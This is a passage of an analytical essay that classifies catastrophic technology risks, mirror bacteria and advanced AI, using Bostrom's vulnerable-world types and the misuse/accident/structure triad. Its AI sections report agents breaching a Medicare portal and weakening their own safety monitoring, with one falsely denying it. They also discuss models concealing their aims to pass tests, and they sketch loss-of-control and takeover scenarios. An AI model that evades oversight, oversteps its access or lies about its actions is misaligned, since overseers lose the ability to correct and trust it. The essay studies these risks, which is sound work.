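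Mirror life fits Type-0 imperfectly because the danger was not completely hidden. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* and BBC Science Focus both cover the subject's history, which includes a warning in the journal *Science* as early as 1992. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly. In the legal terms used earlier, this looks more like negligence by a whole field than an unforeseeable accident. Type-0 also requires devastation to be the default outcome, which is a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out."

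Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion isn't strong. Short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and he expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror cells. He thinks drug-resistant germs are a greater threat. WHO agrees that a few existing antibiotics might work, but points out that nobody could treat every affected species. If Perrin is right, mirror bacteria don't fit any of Bostrom's types. Scientists can study his objections using mirror molecules, without building an organism.

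Although the biology stayed the same, the warning changed the classification, because a danger that people know about cannot be Type-0. The placements in this table are inferences from the definitions, and all assume that the fears are justified.

| What happens | Bostrom's type | The triad |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who see no danger build a mirror bacterium, and it escapes | Type-0 | Accident |
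| A laboratory ignores the warning, and its bacterium escapes | Type-2a if rivalry drove it, otherwise no named type | Accident, possibly with structural causes |
| A state builds one as a deterrent | Type-2a | Structural risk, and misuse if the state releases it |
| Small groups become able to build one | Type-1 | Misuse |

Mirror life is a long way from being a Type-1 vulnerability. Most estimates of when anybody could build a mirror organism fall between 10 and 30 years from now, and Glickstein (2026) gives the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Building one would take large investments and major advances. But according to a United Nations University summary, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that progress could lower the cost and complexity, increasing "the range of actors" who might try.

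Engineers might reduce the risk of an accident by making a mirror bacterium that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but this would barely reduce the risk of misuse. In Think Global Health, two of the scientists behind the warning argue that such a bacterium might be safe but could never be secure, because someone with moderate training could remove the safeguards. So although the first mirror bacterium would be very hard to make, a dangerous copy would be much easier. States have no apparent reason to use such an indiscriminate weapon, but the two scientists think an extremist group might want one.

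This is why Adamala and colleagues oppose creating even mirror bacteria with safeguards. According to an article in Think Global Health, all known work aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing such work after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. For now, scientists have dealt with the danger by persuasion, without the global surveillance that Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would need. They had unusual advantages, since the technology was at least a decade away, few people were working on it, and it offered little that mirror molecules alone could not.

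They also had to explain the danger in public, which could give somebody the idea. Szilard faced the same dilemma in the "easy nukes" scenario. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends anticipating such hazards before the work begins and weighing how much the information would help good and bad actors. By that standard, the 2024 warning was well timed. It persuaded the people who might have built a mirror bacterium to stop, at a time when an extremist who read it still had no way to make one. Publishing the same article would be much harder to justify once a small team could build the bacterium.

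Scientists have yet to agree on where mirror-life research should stop. Few want to ban mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may become useful drugs. Some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, while others think it would be a useful tool and still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus that the line shouldn't lie just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach would then put the whole world at risk. One proposal would let DNA companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not anything resembling a whole genome. If governments adopted this rule now, they would prevent a Type-1 vulnerability a decade or more before it could arise.

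## Advanced AI under both classifications

Arguments exist for placing advanced AI under each of Bostrom's four types and each class of the triad. Several could be right at once, because criminals, companies and governments use the same systems for different purposes. Events in 2026 bear on many of the arguments' premises.

### Capable models in many hands

AI would create a Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction) if a small group could use it to do enormous damage, a great many people had access to it, and defenders failed to stop enough of the attacks.

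The premise about access has the most evidence. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

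The evidence for enormous damage is much weaker. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. But the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

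Under the triad, these attacks are misuse. They don't fit any of Bostrom's types, because each does too little harm. The US government estimated that the NotPetya worm of 2017, one of the costliest cyberattacks ever, did about $10 billion of damage. Halving world output for more than a decade would take about 5,000 attacks of that size every year. There are many attackers partly because the harm is limited. Bostrom notes that some hackers have cut off a city's vital services to extort money. But if AI made cyberattacks much deadlier, a smaller share of hackers would probably be willing to launch them.

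The calculation assumes separate attacks. A single attack that spread through power grids, or through software that most companies use, might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar danger from accidents. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. This is one reason they want to avoid concentrating power in a few companies.

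Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society, and they expect people to stay in control of AI. They think that training a model to refuse harmful requests will never be a reliable defence against misuse, because the model lacks the context of the request. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a thief. They would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems, where the attacks land. AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them.

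Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI will spread slowly because organizations have to rebuild their work around it. This may limit job losses but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganize anything. Slow adoption may even favour the attacker. A criminal can switch to a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need a year, a budget and a contractor to do the same. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended.

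The British report supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that familiar defences still work where people use them. It is weaker evidence about future models, which may find new kinds of attack. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access can gain only a few months, and they would rather spend money on making society resilient. But those months may help a lot if defenders can use the model then to repair flaws. The case for Type-1 is stronger in biology, where a single released pathogen can spread by itself.

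### A race between developers

Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Type-2a (powerful actors), because the leader may launch an unsafe system to stay ahead. Under the triad, a resulting disaster would be an accident, with the race as its structural cause.

Bostrom cites a model of an AI race from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1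 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when the safety level s is µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

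Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas with µ = 2, which means the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
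|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and greater enmity make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing. Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than caution. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first among many. With µ = 10 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 0.75 per cent with two teams and 0.04 per cent with five.

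The race is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because changing one team's behaviour would barely reduce the risk. In the bottom row, when the five teams know nothing about capabilities, each chooses s = 0.4. If one of them switched to complete safety, its chance of winning would fall from 20 to about 3 per cent, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 60 to 58 per cent. If all five switched, each would still have a 20 per cent chance of winning and the risk would disappear. Every team would prefer that, so the disaster comes from a failure to coordinate, as Type-2a requires.

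The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything and that no regulator can punish a careless team. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut corners on safety were common in meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and that regulation ended them by making companies pay for their carelessness. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect any AI races to stay within particular sectors, where ordinary regulation can deal with them. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

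A regulator can punish a company after a crash, but not after a disaster that also destroys the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a sufficiently large and careless company might destroy civilization along with itself. They also expect AI risks to arise mainly during deployment, and much less during development. That expectation looks doubtful after 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that advanced models had reached the systems of real organizations during evaluations.

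### Attempts to slow the race

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development, pausing some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities.

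Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

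A developer can pause in the middle of a race without contradicting the race model. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause for two weeks and stay ahead, so OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of what it would do with a rival one week behind.

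Agreement between developers would be a more reliable brake. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

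In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point if each company judges its own safeguards, because it could then raise the limit whenever it wanted. If an outside body judged the safeguards, a company could not raise the limit at will.

The limits also need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always splits its probability equally between two possible next words has a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss.

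Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished system capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In the race model's terms, a limit on loss would cap one source of capability and leave the teams racing on another.

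In the race model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks, which is also a reason to worry about publishing such figures. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Publishing loss curves therefore makes sense if a binding agreement follows, but might be worse than not publishing them if the race continues.

Other proposals would make the limits easier to check. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation set out by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much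 AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

A law binding every developer in one country would remove most of the pressure between domestic rivals, but developers abroad would still be free to race. Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is an authority that can bind states.

### Many reasonable delegations

Humanity could also lose control gradually, without a race, a sudden disaster or an AI system that plots against anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and a company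 that sells to workers has to make things they want. If AI replaces the workers, both this dependence and people's deliberate influence weaken.

Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so companies that keep close human oversight will lose out to those that don't. Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they stop investing in learning it, which speeds up the change.

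A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to automate is. Suppose a million equal firms employ everybody, and one of them replaces half its workers with AI that costs a tenth as much, saving 45 per cent of its wage bill. The dismissed workers stop spending their wages, but all million firms share that loss, so the firm saves about 900,000 times as much as it loses in sales. If every firm does the same, half of all wages disappear. The owners of the AI may spend the money instead, so total demand need not fall, but workers will have much less influence over what the economy produces.

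This matches most of the definition of Type-2b (many small harms), because many actors have an ordinary incentive to act and each does only slight damage. It is also structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since one firm's restraint would change almost nothing.

The combined harm, however, may not count as devastation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. World output might be booming in both cases, so only a huge death toll would meet Bostrom's threshold. Permanent relative disempowerment would fall short of that threshold, but it could meet the supposedly stricter version of his hypothesis,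 which covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Bostrom's remedy for Type-2b dangers, treaties and governments able to enforce them, may also fail, because disempowerment could weaken governments' commitment to their own citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent people who no longer fund it. Companies that gain from automation could also use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. Chin similarly expects people to manage the risk mostly downstream, through how society adopts AI and by ensuring that everyone's basic needs are met.

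Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and checking what AI systems do. They think companies will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The wider economy has behaved as they predicted. They report that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about misuse, accepts that American growth has been average and that employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable.

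The argument about errors holds only while human supervisors catch more mistakes than they cause, and the figures on working hours predate today's AI agents. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect normal employment figures at an early stage.

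*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that gradual accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weak premise. The pauses and proposed limits of 2026 are attempts to interrupt that progress, though so far they have been brief or unfinished.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses, weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

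Accumulative risk fits Type-2b less neatly than gradual disempowerment does. A few malicious people cause some of the disruptions and faulty systems cause others, so misuse, accidents and structure all contribute. The final trigger could be almost anything, as in the collapses Liu and colleagues describe, where a minor hazard is enough once society is fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about gradual social harm, but they blame the ordinary course of capitalism more than attackers, and they doubt it would end civilization.

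### Misalignment after decades of warnings

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, fits the triad's 2019 definition of an accident. The corresponding type in the vulnerable world typology would be Type-0 (hidden danger), but misalignment has been widely publicized. Kasirzadeh traces the warnings back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 alluded to machines dominating humanity. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that conflict with what people want. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind.

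Publicity about the dangers of AI doesn't rule out a Type-0 vulnerability, because a well-known danger can still be much larger than sensible people think. Suppose all governments and developers trusted one another, considered the warnings, judged the risk negligible and went ahead. If they were wrong, the disaster would result from misjudgment rather than a failure to coordinate, as Type-0 requires.

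A world that followed Narayanan and Kapoor would be in that position if they were wrong. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

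The leading developers are more worried. Kaplan cites uncertainty about alignment as a reason to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight, and OpenAI's leaders say they want limits. If developers would slow down if their rivals did, then a disaster caused by racing ahead belongs to Type-2a. The developers may not mean what they say, since supporting a limit requires little sacrifice until it blocks a product release.

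Incidents involving OpenAI's agents are smaller test cases. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

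Under the 2019 triad, all of these are accidents, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also ask whether competition had rushed the testing. The incidents don't fit any of Bostrom's types, because the harm was far too small, but they show how a familiar danger can contain a hidden one. OpenAI knew that agents might misbehave, but apparently didn't know that ordinary instructions would lead them to weaken its monitoring. The Castle Bravo designers made a similar mistake about lithium-7.

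A model that conceals its aims could also bring back the hidden element, because people would know that AI systems in general can be misaligned but wrongly believe that this one was safe. Fortune cites research by Anthropic and others which found that a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, does not always accurately reflect its motives. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to lie in this reasoning.

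Suppose developers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that a safe model always passes their test. If a dangerous model passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.5 per cent. If a dangerous model can conceal its aims and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 4.5 per cent. Developers who assumed the 10 per cent rate when the true rate was 90 per cent would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly nine, and might launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

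This would be Type-0 only if well-coordinated developers made the same mistake after ordinary scrutiny. That is less plausible now that people discuss concealment openly, because careful developers will expect a dangerous model to pass some tests, even if they cannot tell whether a particular model is dangerous. If developers know their tests may be worthless and launch anyway to stay ahead, the case is Type-2a.

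Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, that better AI also improves the detection of deception, and that a system has to perform well in less important work before anybody trusts it with important decisions. This last requirement is a good way to catch a system that misreads its instructions, but it works less well against one that behaves properly until it has enough power to stop doing so.

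### A class of its own

Recent classifications have tried to separate misalignment from ordinary accidents, though they don't agree on how. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Shah and colleagues divide what the triad called accidents into mistakes, in which the AI system does harm without knowing that it will, and misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Testing finds many mistakes, but a misaligned system may behave well in tests, so Shah and colleagues would also monitor it and restrict its access.

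To Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, a misaligned system works as somebody designed or commanded it to, but the design or command failed to express what people wanted. Under the DeepMind definition, the classification of the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring depends on whether the agents knew that OpenAI would object, and one agent's false denial is some evidence that it knew. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, an agent that followed a loosely worded instruction too literally would be misaligned even if it did not know that anyone would object.

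The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has changed less. Its 2026 edition sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, the most serious possible result of misalignment.

| Version | Intended harm | Ordinary failure | Misalignment | Competition and wider social effects |
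|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment | Structural risks |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment | Arms races and systemic risks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

A separate class for misalignment makes it easier to choose technical defences, but it doesn't determine the type in Bostrom's typology, which depends on why people went ahead with a technology and how many could have done so. The same misaligned system could be a Type-2a case if rivalry led its developer to launch it, or a Type-0 case if everyone had misjudged the danger. If small teams could also build such systems, carelessness would be enough to cause a disaster, as with the button that 500 people could press by accident,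 and the danger would fit none of Bostrom's types.

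## AI that discovers other dangerous technologies, or guards against them

Both classifications rest on the assumption that people invent a technology and then use it. AI fits this assumption poorly because it can do some of the inventing, act without anyone choosing each step, and watch for dangers from other technologies.

### The power to discover

In April 2025, Nielsen argued that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would confer, whoever holds it. He thinks most debate about AI and human extinction focuses wrongly on whether such a system might escape human control, and that people who find this implausible often dismiss the whole danger. The system might quickly find cheap "recipes for ruin" that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. In his leading example, a member of a doomsday cult asks the AI to design a highly contagious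 and deadly virus and to help release it.

Nielsen argues that training one AI system to refuse dangerous requests does nothing to make the next one refuse. Armies, open-source groups and some companies will want systems without such restrictions, and people can often remove them from a published model. He cites a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

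*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds the case of Evo 2, a biological AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left every virus that infects humans, animals or plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. Nielsen thinks further training would almost certainly undo this. Gene therapists have a good reason to do that training, because they use modified human viruses to deliver treatments. Knowing how to get a treatment past the immune system would also help an attacker.

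He compares aligning a single AI system to making matches "safe". Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than through the design of matches. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on these measures and still lost $55 billion to fires, a combined 1.9 per cent of its output.

Nielsen takes several sceptical replies seriously. One is that an attacker could already find the information with a search engine. He thinks this was reasonable when AI systems were weak, but that they are getting better at combining scattered results, which is much of what an outstanding scientist does. The reply he considers best is that humanity will cope as it usually has, by letting people innovate and fixing problems as they appear. For example, governments could use AI to help control laboratory equipment and screen genetic sequences.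 He accepts that this approach works for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term. But he doubts that institutions can keep up if AI speeds up discovery ten or a hundred times, because defending a whole society takes laws, buildings and habits that change slowly.

Another reply, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* attributes to sceptics, is that AI can't discover anything really new because language models only learn from existing science. This argument is much weaker now that AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, as they did in 2026. But making a weapon, unlike proving a theorem, usually requires a laboratory. In the paper's model of proliferation, AI quickly shortens design work, while the supply of materials and the laws of physics set hard limits. Those limits protect people against any weapon that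 needs something scarce, but not against a true recipe for ruin, which by definition is cheap and easy to make. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such recipes exist.

Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work increases the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up their development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if one superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, aligning that system is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment matters but that companies will pay for it anyway, so individuals can do more good by working on something else. This is plausible for alignment that makes a product pleasant to use, but much less plausible for precautions that make a company lose its lead.

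### A faster hand in the urn

An AI that invents things doesn't fit any one of Bostrom's four types, because each type describes how a particular technology leads to devastation. The AI might discover an easy weapon, a way to find submarines, a profitable pollutant or an experiment with a hidden flaw. In terms of Bostrom's urn, it speeds up the drawing of balls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly lists dangerous new technology, alongside racing and proliferation, as a factor that makes other risks worse.

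*A Toy Model for Technological Existential Risk* suggests estimating the chance of drawing a black ball with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet from the number of times it could have happened. It counts only technologies that cause human extinction as black balls. After n harmless draws, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m balls is black. If humanity has drawn 10,000 harmless balls and draws 100 a year, the chance of a black ball in the next ten years is about 9 per cent. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

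These percentages mean little on their own. The rule treats every mixture of balls as equally likely at the start, even an urn that is mostly black, and the record of past draws could never include an extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Comparing them still shows that drawing balls faster brings the danger forward without adding any black ones to the urn, since humanity would face the same 50 per cent chance over a century at the old speed.

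Whether that makes things worse depends on what other technologies come out of the urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that faster progress also brings antidotes sooner. For example, if a small group could one day wreck a planet's atmosphere, settlements on other planets would protect the species, and faster progress might establish them in time. A critic replied in the comments that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it, since someone could use the planet-wrecking tool once, in one place, long before any settlement could survive alone. The author answered that an antidote counts only if it is cheap enough, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. But even a cheap vaccine has to reach billions of people, and the critic's point seems right for any weapon that works on first use.

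Bostrom thinks people can influence the order in which they draw balls from the urn. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and his revised urn, with its textured balls, elastic bands and crowd of prospectors, allows for this. He also supposes that the urn is "highly tubular", since some inventions have to come before others. Even a one-month delay could matter, he says, if a technology is dangerous every month until a defence is ready.

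Each of these corrections to the urn metaphor bears on AI. If developers can partly predict which technologies will be dangerous, they could direct AI research towards vaccines and away from pathogens. Links between technologies make that harder, because a model good at designing gene therapies can also design pathogens. And because many developers are working at once, no single one decides which technologies are discovered.

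Ćirković thinks Bostrom still leaves too much to chance. He would look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Researchers would map possible technologies and the inventions each one requires, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. He compares the task to repairing a modern car, which has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic only needs to know which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. He expects AI and other heavy computation to do more and more of this forecasting.

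He concedes that the space of technologies may be too complex to map, and that the worst threats may work through society in ways that are hard to model, such as a far more powerful version of today's deepfakes. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Orville Wright said no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. That shows only that some confident pessimists were wrong. The comparison with a car also makes his case look stronger than it is, because engineers designed the car and know what every part is for, whereas nobody designed the space of possible inventions.

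A good map would itself be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by telling people what to look for. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. According to Nielsen, that remark and others in McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, and a lack of fissile material may be all that has kept anyone from building one. A map detailed enough to steer research would contain many such hints, so whoever drew it would have to keep parts of it secret.

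The triad does not easily classify the discovery itself, which harms nobody. If someone later uses a dangerous recipe the AI discovered, they are misusing the recipe rather than the AI, and switching off the AI would not stop them. The structural perspective fits better, because it covers how easily dangerous capabilities spread.

### When the AI is the actor

AI agents already carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Read literally, Bostrom's definition of the apocalyptic residual would include such a system if its aims required the destruction of civilization. But he places the residual within a "recognizably human" range of motives, spread among individuals and states, and he was clearly thinking of people.

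Including AI systems would also change the calculation, which assumes a large number of people who differ from one another. If each of a million people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being willing to destroy a city, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is. A million copies of one AI model share the same training, so if the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, almost certainly none of the copies is, but in the rare case that the model is willing, all of them are. Real copies probably fall somewhere between independent and identical, because they receive different instructions and may respond to them differently.

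Bostrom sees little hope of changing the motives of enough of the people who would cause mass destruction, but developers routinely change the dispositions of AI models by training them. Altering motives is therefore a much more promising remedy for AI systems than for people, although it works only on models whose developers apply it.

Type-2a (powerful actors) suits an AI system better than the residual does, because it requires ability and incentive but not malice. Nielsen describes a takeover in much the same way, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity because doing so is convenient, just as people have wiped out species that were in their way. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so AI systems with very different aims could face the same incentive, much as most governments would fear a first strike.

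Unlike a nuclear state, an AI system starts with only the power that people give it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "state of vulnerability" for the point at which an advanced system has, or could get by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The term describes a particular system and what its operators let it do, whereas Bostrom's vulnerabilities are those of a whole civilization.

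In principle, people could prevent this vulnerability by withholding permissions. The *Playbook* considers this implausible because economic and strategic pressures push companies and states to grant them. It also says nobody could reliably tell beforehand whether a system was about to cause a loss of control. The remaining option is layers of safeguards, which would have to work for as long as the system is in service. Nielsen gives some evidence that people hand over power when it suits them. Trading algorithms, for instance, contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

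The triad fits AI actors less well, because misuse requires a person who uses the system unethically. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to win a contract, and the agent decides to break into a competitor's network, shutting down a hospital that depends on it. The manager chose neither the break-in nor the harm. Under the 2019 definitions this is an accident, although the agent carried out its plan exactly. If the manager knew that the agent tended to do such things, the case is closer to misuse. If another AI agent gave the instruction, only the people who connected the two agents can be blamed.

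Nielsen says that misuse and rogue AI can't be fully separated, because how people deal with one affects the other. A system that always obeyed its user would never go rogue, but it would be ideal for a cultist who wants a virus. A system that refused every harmful order would have to act on its own judgement against its user's wishes, and its developers would need great confidence in that judgement. Nielsen cares more about how much power there is than about who directs it. This puts him closer to Bostrom's typology than to the triad, although he concentrates on cheap recipes, while Bostrom's hypothesis also covers technologies that only a rich state could afford.

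### Watching everybody

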